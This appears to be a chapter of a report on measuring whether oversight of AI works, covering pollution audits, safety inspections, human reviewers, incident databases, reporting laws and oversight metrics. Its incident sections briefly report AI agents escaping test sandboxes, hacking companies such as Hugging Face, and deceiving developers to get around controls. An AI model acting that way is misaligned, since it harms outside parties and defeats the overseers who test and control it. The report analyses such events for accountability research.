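All these cases became public because somebody had a reason to talk about them. OpenAI wanted to explain why an expected model would not appear, and Axon's advisers resigned over a plan that had already made the news. When a review board asks for a small change and gets it, neither side has much reason to tell anyone, and confidentiality agreements may forbid disclosure.

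Suppose companies carry out 1,000 reviews of AI systems. In ten, the reviewers stop a product, and in another ten, managers override the reviewers and a public dispute follows. The other 980 end in approval or minor changes. If outsiders hear about half of the first 20 cases but only 1% of the rest, they will know of ten dramatic cases and about ten ordinary ones. Dramatic cases will seem to make up about half of all reviews, though they actually make up 2%.

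Companies publicise oversight decisions that make them look responsible, while departing advisers, journalists and lawyers publicise failures. News coverage can therefore make oversight look better or worse than it is, depending on who is talking, so counting reported successes and failures is a poor way to measure how often oversight works.

The Oversight Board's tracker avoids part of this problem because it lists every recommendation, including the dull ones and those Meta rejected. But the board chooses its cases from a vast number of appeals and prefers those that raise difficult or important questions, so its record is a poor guide to how Meta treats an ordinary post.

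## Experiments on audits, inspections and human reviewers

Researchers can choose at random which organisations get a form of oversight and then measure every organisation in both groups, so they don't have to rely on cases that happen to become public. With enough organisations, this also removes the selection effect, because careful ones are equally likely to end up in either group. Some of the best studies of this kind are about factory pollution and workplace injuries rather than AI.

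### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure their pollution. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves, as audited companies do almost everywhere. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for two years at 233 factories, chosen at random. Another 240 kept the old system. The reform had four parts:

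- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

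The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system, and found that auditors there had been inventing results. The auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with most readings just below it. When the engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% were above the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The reform reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories under the reformed system. The improvement therefore came at least partly from the new incentives, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

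Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary.) This is evidence at the fourth level, reduced harm, or at least less of the pollution that causes it. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the extreme readings were real.

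Better audits reduced pollution most at the dirtiest factories, probably because an honest report was most likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Both groups had audits, so the experiment measures the effect of changing auditors' incentives, not of introducing audits. It also can't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every factory in the reformed system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked became more accurate even at factories under the old system. This suggests that the bonus and the checks mattered, but the researchers did not assign either at random.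 Two years may also have been too short for auditors and engineers to start colluding.

### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that had not been picked. The inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise. The data are compatible with reductions of 2% to 18% in injuries and 8% to 51% in costs.

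The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove employers out of business. This offers limited reassurance, at least about sales, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

Levine (2012) testified to Congress that earlier studies had struggled to measure the effect of inspections because inspectors often visit after a serious accident. An employer that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if the inspection has no effect. The same problem would arise if researchers studied AI companies that hired an auditor after a scandal.

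Inspectors also make employers keep better records, which can produce a detection effect. After the federal regulator fined a few large manufacturers millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large plants more than doubled. Levine and colleagues therefore ignored employers' injury logs. They counted claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because an inspection doesn't change an employer's reasons for recording those claims.

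The study provides weaker evidence than a clinical trial, though Levine compared it to one. Cal/OSHA chose employers at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build their comparison group from uninspected employers in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected employers they visited, so the comparison group may have included some that Cal/OSHA had picked but never inspected. The US Department of Labor accordingly rated the causal evidence as "moderate" in its review. In the study's favour, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

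The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a proper lottery to select workplaces for inspection and covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, the selected workplaces had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than the others. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. One reason the figure is small is that about a fifth of the selected workplaces were not inspected, while about a quarter of the others were inspected within three years.

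The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The 9% is the effect of an actual inspection over a longer period, while the 3% is the effect of being selected for one. The 3% is the more cautious figure to rely on because the researchers had fixed the method behind it in advance. They also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

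Levine's testimony includes a warning about voluntary schemes. The federal regulator runs one whose members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but employers need low injury rates to join. Suppose 100 average employers adopt the scheme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some will have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join. The scheme will then seem to have reduced its members' injuries. A certificate for AI systems that pass a test could look effective for the same reason.

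### How AI audits differ

The conflict of interest in Gujarat is also common in AI. A company that signed the White House accord hires its own auditor, and New York employers choose and pay the people who audit their hiring tools. The Gujarat results are a good reason to distrust such audit reports, but we can't use them to estimate how many AI audits are wrong.

Checking an auditor's work could be easier for some AI systems than for factories. A second auditor could recalculate the hardware chain's selection rates from the same records without travelling, but would need the complete records, which the vendor may refuse to provide. Tests of the most capable models are harder to repeat. The result can depend on how long the evaluators tried to make the model misbehave, so two honest teams may get different results.

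Gujarat also had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that enforced them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator ordered utilities disconnected at about one in ten of the factories that filed audits. If New York City copied the four Gujarat reforms, its bias auditors would probably report more honestly, but the bias audit law would still not penalise an employer for a bad result.

Workplace inspectors also have the advantage of being able to order an employer to fit a guard on a machine. The effects of their inspections are easier to measure too, because injured workers file claims that researchers can count, while rejected job applicants usually file nothing.

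### Naming companies in public

Public audits of AI don't need a regulator. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used pictures of members of parliament with a range of skin tones, and found that products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

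Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The error rates were as follows:

| Company | Named in the original audit | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
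| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

This comparison does not show that publicity made the difference, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse start, or not at all. With only five companies, one unusual product can also change the result. The researchers did not choose the companies at random. They added Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos because it had publicly discussed the original audit, so one of the two companies not named in that audit had responded to the same publicity. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the study does not prove that the original audit caused the companies' response.

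IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their new versions, which makes it more likely that the audit had an effect. IBM released its update 66 days after the researchers sent it the results, and the other two companies took about 190 days. IBM may have been faster because it took the criticism seriously, or because an update was already on the way. The audit probably influenced at least the timing and focus of these updates, which would be a changed decision, the third level of effect.

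The episode also shows why someone other than the company should repeat the test. IBM reported that its new version made mistakes on 3.5% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which leaves out many of the difficult photographs.

These figures are old and can't be used to judge current products. Later audits found that the problem extended well beyond the original test. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined 189 face recognition algorithms from across the industry. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), Samuel Dooley and colleagues tested whether products from Amazon, Microsoft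 and Google could find a face in a degraded image. The products failed more often on people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine.

A company can therefore repair the fault an audit publicises and leave similar faults elsewhere. It is also unclear whether the repair reduced harm. Guessing someone's gender correctly doesn't stop the police from arresting the wrong person after a false match, and more accurate software may encourage wider surveillance. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police, at least for a time. Those decisions probably mattered more to people at risk of wrongful arrest, but they followed nationwide protests over racism in policing, so they were only partly due to the audits.

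### Recruiters and bankers with biased advice

Audits examine a system periodically, but many laws, including the EU's AI Act, also expect a person to oversee its use. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such oversight prevents discrimination and reported the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues).

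First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A "fair" version used neither.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks then chose between applicants in 12 pairs. 460 of the professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. Those with AI advice saw a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The researchers also told them whether the AI used gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

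Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias, but the EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Centre that ran the study, notes that it did not eliminate it. Bias by nationality did not fall. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, which they could still see even when the AI ignored it. An employer that removes a characteristic from its software may also need to hide it from the recruiter.

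The EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in an earlier summary that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which seems to contradict the idea that they followed it too readily. Both can be true if overseers often made their own choices but failed to give the discriminatory AI less weight than the other one.

The payments may explain some of this, because participants in the hiring task earned more if the person they chose solved more sums, and nothing rewarded fairness. The generic hiring model had also been more accurate in development, at 91% compared with 85%. Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and followed the advice anyway. In later interviews with 13 participants, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. Real recruiters also risk discrimination lawsuits, which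 could make them more careful than people in an online experiment.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and they often overrule it in the wrong cases. Green argues that the policies can also do harm by making faulty tools look safe. An agency can then buy software that it could not otherwise defend, and when the software harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

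Suppose the hardware chain's lawyers would have rejected a tool that dismissed applicants automatically, but they accept it after the vendor adds an "approve" button that a recruiter must click. If the recruiter approves nearly everything, applicants are worse off than if the oversight rule had never existed, because without the rule the chain would not have bought the tool.

The argument therefore depends on two claims. Many experiments support the first, that reviewers miss errors. The second, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse tools, is plausible but much harder to test, because researchers would need to know what the agencies would have bought without the rules. Some would have bought the same software and used it with no reviewer, and for those agencies even a mediocre reviewer might help.

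Green would keep people in these decisions but require an agency to first justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the planned oversight works. He also proposes that the public be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm in those tests. This seems right, and a failure found in a test does much less damage than one found in use. An employer could, for example, insert some deliberately bad recommendations into a trial and count how many its recruiters catch.

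### When reviewers catch errors

Newer experiments mostly support Green's pessimism about reviewers. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to pick applicants for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or the AI had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose applicants whose race didn't fit stereotypes about the job.

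Wrong AI advice can also mislead experts. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors access to a chatbot's advice on six written cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those who saw correct advice scored about 85% for their diagnoses, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm from bad advice but not whether doctors do better alone.

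Practice may not do much to help people disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes its authors' own experiment, in which people did not learn to do this even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

There is also good evidence of oversight that worked. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody noticed at the time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with those the system should have shown. They report that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it.

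This was an accident rather than a randomised experiment, but it involved staff doing their normal work. They had reason to doubt the wrong scores because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. In the European hiring experiment, participants had only the six characteristics that the researchers had collected for the AI. They could disagree with the AI's priorities, but they had no other information to help them catch a mistake.

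Reviewers' accuracy can also depend on when they see an AI system's advice. In two experiments published in 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people use a supposed AI system to help them judge whether defendants were guilty. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly if they saw it before making their own judgement. A simple way to apply this in hiring would be to have recruiters rate a CV before they see the tool's score, but this would take longer, and employers usually buy these tools to save time.

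### Conditions that mattered

These studies tested different things in different places, so comparing them can only suggest why some checks worked. One likely reason is that the checkers' income didn't depend on the organisations they checked. Gujarat's auditors became more honest once their income no longer depended on pleasing the factory, and California's inspectors never depended on the employers they visited. Raji and Buolamwini were also independent of the companies they tested. Independent pay is unlikely to be enough by itself, though. Duflo and colleagues expected that auditors who received a higher fee with no checks on their work would just keep the extra money.

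In Gujarat, engineers made it riskier for auditors to lie by repeating some of their readings, and a fifth of the readings was enough. Few employers recheck a sample of the work of staff who review AI decisions. A manager who counts how many cases a recruiter finishes, but never checks whether the recruiter overruled the tool correctly, rewards quick approval.

Publicity seems to matter most when nobody has the power to impose a penalty. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports to the factory and the regulator, and pollution fell without a public campaign. *Gender Shades* had no legal force and relied on pressure from newspapers, customers and competitors. That pressure can work on a famous company with a fault that is easy to explain, but bad publicity is less of a threat to a vendor that most applicants have never heard of.

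Time and information are probably the most important conditions for people who review individual decisions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Suppose the hardware chain gives a recruiter 400 scored CVs to review in an eight-hour day. The recruiter would have 72 seconds for each one, which is enough time to agree with the score but hardly enough to ring a former employer. If the recruiter instead checked a random 40 of them, there would be 12 minutes for each. The recruiter would miss any mistakes in the other 360, but would be much more likely to find out if the tool was marking down older people.

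## Incident records as a measure of harm

Most harm from AI leaves no record as reliable as the insurance claims that researchers used to count workplace injuries. Researchers and journalists often use public lists of AI incidents instead, which cover events where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Regulators have also begun to collect reports. The number of incidents in these records depends both on how many problems occurred and on how many people noticed and reported them, so a drop in that number is not necessarily evidence of reduced harm, the fourth level of effect.

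### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on the public to submit news articles and other reports about AI systems that did harm or nearly did. Editors check each submission and either open a new incident or add the report to an existing one, so an event with many reports counts once. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used a later copy with 1,365 incidents.

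The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automatic. Software searches a very large collection of news articles, groups those about the same event, and labels the event an incident if it caused harm or a hazard if it could have caused harm. The monitor adds hundreds of events in a typical month, far more than the AI Incident Database, so the two totals are not comparable.

Both lists depend mainly on news coverage. The older applicants whom the hardware chain's tool wrongly rejects would appear in neither unless one of them found out and a journalist reported it. In IBM's survey, nearly 2,600 executives said that an AI incident had reached their company's leadership within a year. That is almost twice the total number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, although many of the incidents in the survey were probably minor.

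Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. But trends differ by type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), about a quarter of the database, and nearly all of them dated from 2023 or later. The 75 incidents they classed as involving driverless cars showed no clear trend between 2014 and early 2025, with never more than four in a month. A rise in the total is therefore weak evidence of whether any particular kind of AI has become more dangerous.

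Incident counts for the latest months can also be misleading. Reports about driverless cars appeared on average 170 days after the event, so a recent fall in the count may only mean that some reports have not yet appeared.

Readers can easily mistake a list of incidents for a measurement of harm. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported the post as a "study" that had found this fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's creator, Sean McGregor, present this episode as a warning.

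### What companies must report

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps because they don't depend on a journalist's interest. The main rules differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
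| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful general models | Similar harm, and serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office | 15 days, but 10 for a death, 5 for a security breach and 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", mostly those that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
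| California's driverless car rules | Companies testing the cars on public roads | Every collision | Department of Motor Vehicles | 10 days |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the EU duty to report serious incidents is meant, among other things, to give early warning of dangerous patterns and to make developers accountable for their systems. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count as a serious incident, so the hardware chain's vendor might have to report it.

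It is less clear when that duty begins in practice. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the Act began to apply generally in August 2026 and lists no new date for Article 73. But that article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the requirements for these until December 2027 at the earliest. A vendor could therefore argue that it has nothing to report until then.

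Companies can also report more than the law requires. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI filed a report that the AI Act may not have required. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An official count can therefore include voluntary reports from cautious companies and omit similar events at companies that interpret their duties narrowly.

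California's definition excludes the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in injured nobody and caused no harm that the law would class as catastrophic. SB 53 also exempts the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law does cover some cases without injury, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not if the deception happens in a test meant to provoke it.

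Reports under SB 53 go to the state's emergency services office, not the public. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year. If a summary contains no incidents, readers will know that no developer reported an event that met the definition, but not whether AI agents escaped from their test environments.

### How less harm can produce more reports

The number of reports equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that someone detects and reports. Oversight can change both. Suppose the hardware chain's tool wrongly rejects 100 qualified older applicants in a year, and 10% of them realise what happened and complain. The chain then sets up a committee, which makes the vendor correct the tool and tells every rejected applicant how to ask for a review. The next year the tool wrongly rejects 50 people, but 30% of them complain:

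- Before the committee: 100 × 10% = 10 reports
- After the committee: 50 × 30% = 15 reports

Reports have risen by half, from 10 to 15, although the number of people harmed has halved, from 100 to 50. The detection effect hides the improvement. If only 20% of the 50 had complained, there would have been 10 reports in both years and the committee would have seemed useless.

The same arithmetic can make a careless company look safer, so rewarding companies for low incident counts also rewards them for not looking for harm. Suppose the chain had left the tool unchanged but removed the complaints address from its rejection letters, and the share who complained had fallen to 5%. The 100 wrongful rejections would then have produced only five reports, and the tool would have looked twice as safe.

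The chain could avoid this problem by having experienced recruiters review a random sample of rejected CVs in both years, because the result would not depend on who complained.

Public counts may miss many AI incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them.

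The figures come from one company, one type of event and a lawsuit in which the state has yet to prove its case, so they don't show that the true number of AI incidents is three times the public one. Some of the 80 may have been brief escapes that affected nobody outside OpenAI, and the company may have disclosed the worst ones. But 80 is only the number OpenAI knew about, and the company learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face.

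The lawsuit also illustrates why ranking developers by their disclosures would be misleading. OpenAI has volunteered some cases, including the six reports described in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. KQED noted after the July attack that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped their controls, and warned that this didn't prove other developers had no such cases. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. A ranking made in July would have put Meta and Google ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed their failures.

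### Compliance judged from news reports

Mumtaz and colleagues used the AI Incident Database to check whether public accounts of AI failures contained any sign that companies had monitored their systems, reported incidents or assessed risks beforehand. Starting with the 1,365 incidents, they selected relevant ones from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and similar cases, which left 480. They then compared these with the EU AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

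The companies' own monitoring had found only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had brought the other 456 to light. The study's most striking result is the difference between these groups under the AI Act's rule on monitoring systems after sale:

- Found by internal monitoring: 21 of 24 compliant or partly compliant (87.5%)
- Found by outsiders: 24 of 456 compliant or partly compliant (5.3%)

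Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may directly improve compliance. They recommend it for organisations that can adopt only one measure.

However, much of the gap follows from how they defined compliance. They judged whether a company had complied with the monitoring rule by how the incident was detected and by words about monitoring in the reports. An incident that internal monitoring had found therefore already had one of the signs of compliance.

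The results for the US framework support this explanation. Monitoring was only one of five things the researchers looked for under that framework. They rated 95.8% of internally detected incidents as having high or moderate alignment with it, compared with 58.1% of the others. This gap, a ratio of about 1.6, was much smaller than the ratio of about 17 under the EU rule.

Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 incidents is a small group, and that companies with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, which would be a selection effect. They also note that the database probably misses many incidents that companies find and resolve privately. They report that a gap this large would be very unlikely by chance, but a test for chance can't detect a problem in the definition.

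Another weakness is that software coded the incident reports by searching for keywords. A journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice has little reason to mention the developer's monitoring system, so the software may miss it. Keywords can also produce false matches, since "the company failed to monitor the tool" contains much the same words as "the company monitored the tool". The researchers recommend that future work compare their coding with experts' judgements, which would show how often the software was wrong. That error rate is currently unknown.

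The legal labels are the least reliable part of the study. It found "non-compliance" with the EU AI Act's monitoring rule in 77.1% of incidents, but the rule could not have applied before August 2026 and the paper appeared in May, so none of these companies was breaking it. The 77.1% is therefore the share of incidents whose public reports showed no sign of monitoring that the EU did not yet require. The rule also covers only high-risk systems within the Act's scope, whereas the study's comparison of 24 incidents with 456 includes all 480. The researchers considered the GDPR relevant to only 219 of these.

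Of the three sets of rules, only the GDPR legally bound companies throughout the period. For 92.2% of the 219 incidents, the researchers concluded, cautiously and probably correctly, that there was too little evidence to judge whether the company had complied. They found signs of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4% of incidents, but the GDPR doesn't generally require companies to publish these assessments, so a news report would rarely mention one.

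The finding that outsiders detected 95% of the incidents doesn't show what share of all failures companies catch themselves, because a list compiled from public reports will contain mostly failures that outsiders noticed. But it shows how much the public record depends on journalists, researchers and the people affected.

What happened after the incidents is more useful evidence about oversight. Mumtaz and colleagues found signs that somebody had recalled, suspended or withdrawn the system in 57.5% of them. If the keywords are roughly right, publicity often preceded a changed decision, the third level of effect. Mumtaz and colleagues say that most of these withdrawals followed harm and outside pressure. Companies may react less when a failure stays private.

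### Driverless cars before and after 17 events

A better way to look for an effect is to compare incidents before and after a change. Abraham and colleagues did this for driverless cars, where they could check the database against official records. California requires companies that test these cars on its roads to report the miles they drive and every collision, whether or not the press covers it.

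The two sources hardly agreed. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as rapid growth in incidents. The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% by chance.

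Some of the disagreement comes from what the database includes. It covers incidents outside California, and the researchers' set of 75 included cases involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human is supposed to supervise, and one in which the navigation app Waze sent drivers towards wildfires. The severity ratings were also poorly suited to road safety. They reflected national security impact rather than physical injury, so neither the death of a Tesla driver in 2016 nor that of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 received the highest rating.

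Abraham and colleagues compared average risk in the six months before and after each of 17 events: three fatal crashes, eight actions by regulators, three company decisions and three launches of new services. They based their measure of risk on the number of incidents in the database, and had mileage figures only from December 2020 to November 2024. A change in measured risk could therefore reflect more driving or more press coverage.

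Abraham and colleagues also applied a correction that makes the standard for statistical significance stricter as the number of tests grows. Without it, 17 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would have about a 58% chance (1 − 0.95^17) of producing at least one false alarm, even if there were no real effects. After the correction, none of the 17 changes was significant. The seven events they describe in detail all had a corrected p-value of 0.705, far above 0.05.

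The directions of the changes were no more informative. The researchers expected eight events to reduce risk and nine to increase it. Recorded risk moved as expected after three events in each group, moved the opposite way after four in each group, and changed little after the remaining three events. It fell after the first US federal policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, but rose by even more after that policy's successor a year later.

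The result doesn't show that regulation had no effect, because the database recorded too few incidents to detect anything but a very large change. It averaged about 0.6 driverless car incidents a month, so a six-month period typically contained three or four. Uber also stopped testing within days of the fatal crash in March 2018, so the comparison uses the same months for the crash and the suspension and can't separate their effects.

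The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, shows how an incident count can mislead. One of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and the company suspended its operations that month. Its collisions in the state's records fell to almost zero, but recorded risk in the AI Incident Database rose over the following six months because of the press coverage. Someone using only the database might have concluded that the suspension had increased the danger from the cars.

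Abraham and colleagues found a significant fall in deepfake risk after TikTok introduced a new policy in August 2020, even after correcting for multiple tests. They conclude that a platform can reduce this kind of harm because it controls a place where people share deepfakes. That is plausible, but the data are limited. In the early years, the database recorded only about one deepfake incident every five months. There is no official count to check the result against, and the researchers used the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub to estimate how many people used deepfake tools.

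### Waymo's injury crashes per mile

Road safety researchers can do much better than this when they know how far the cars have driven and how often human drivers crash in similar conditions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reports an analysis by the driverless taxi company Waymo of more than 270 million miles driven up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance.

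The calculation avoids several problems of incident databases. US regulators require driverless car companies to report crashes, so the crash count doesn't depend on press coverage, and dividing by miles driven accounts for exposure. Waymo bases the human crash rate on police records from the areas where its cars operate. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo explained in a 2025 paper that they restrict the comparison to similar roads and adjust the human rate for injury crashes not reported to the police.

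Without these precautions, a comparison can be misleading. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents in the database by 23.4 million driverless miles in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. They warn against comparing this rate with the national figure for human drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the 39 incidents included software faults and near misses, and some happened outside California, while the mileage covered only that state.

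Waymo's figure has weaknesses too. The company chose the method and benefits from a good result, and the size of the reduction depends partly on the adjustment for unreported human crashes. Insurance claims provide a partial check because they don't rely on police reports. In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers would have caused. That study was not fully independent either, but both methods point to a large difference.

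Even if the 82% is exactly right, it measures the safety of a product. It combines the effects of the sensors, software, maps, choice of streets, staff who assist the cars remotely, and rules that Waymo and its regulators impose. The human drivers in the comparison differ from Waymo's cars in all these ways. To measure the effect of an internal safety committee, researchers would need to compare Waymo's cars with similar cars from a developer without one, or study a change in the committee's powers made while the technology stayed much the same.

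State oversight alone can't explain the result, because Cruise tested its cars under the same California rules and had to stop after the accident in San Francisco. The suspension reduced the harm Cruise's cars caused by taking them off the road. Whether it made the city's streets safer overall depends on how passengers travelled instead and how often those vehicles injured someone.

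## Metrics and study designs that could show an effect

Most organisations that oversee AI have no measure of harm as good as Waymo's comparison of injury crashes per mile. Five metrics could bring them much closer to one, but they would still need a comparison that separates the effect of oversight from the effects of other changes.

### Five metrics and how to game them

The metrics below cover every level of effect except the lowest, since a charter or contract is enough to show that a structure exists.

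| Metric | Formula | Data source | How to game it | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Systems reviewed / systems in use | Inventory, checked against contracts and software bills | Leave systems off the inventory | Operates |
| Change rate | Reviews that changed or stopped a deployment / all reviews | Review records and version histories | Count trivial edits | Changes decisions |
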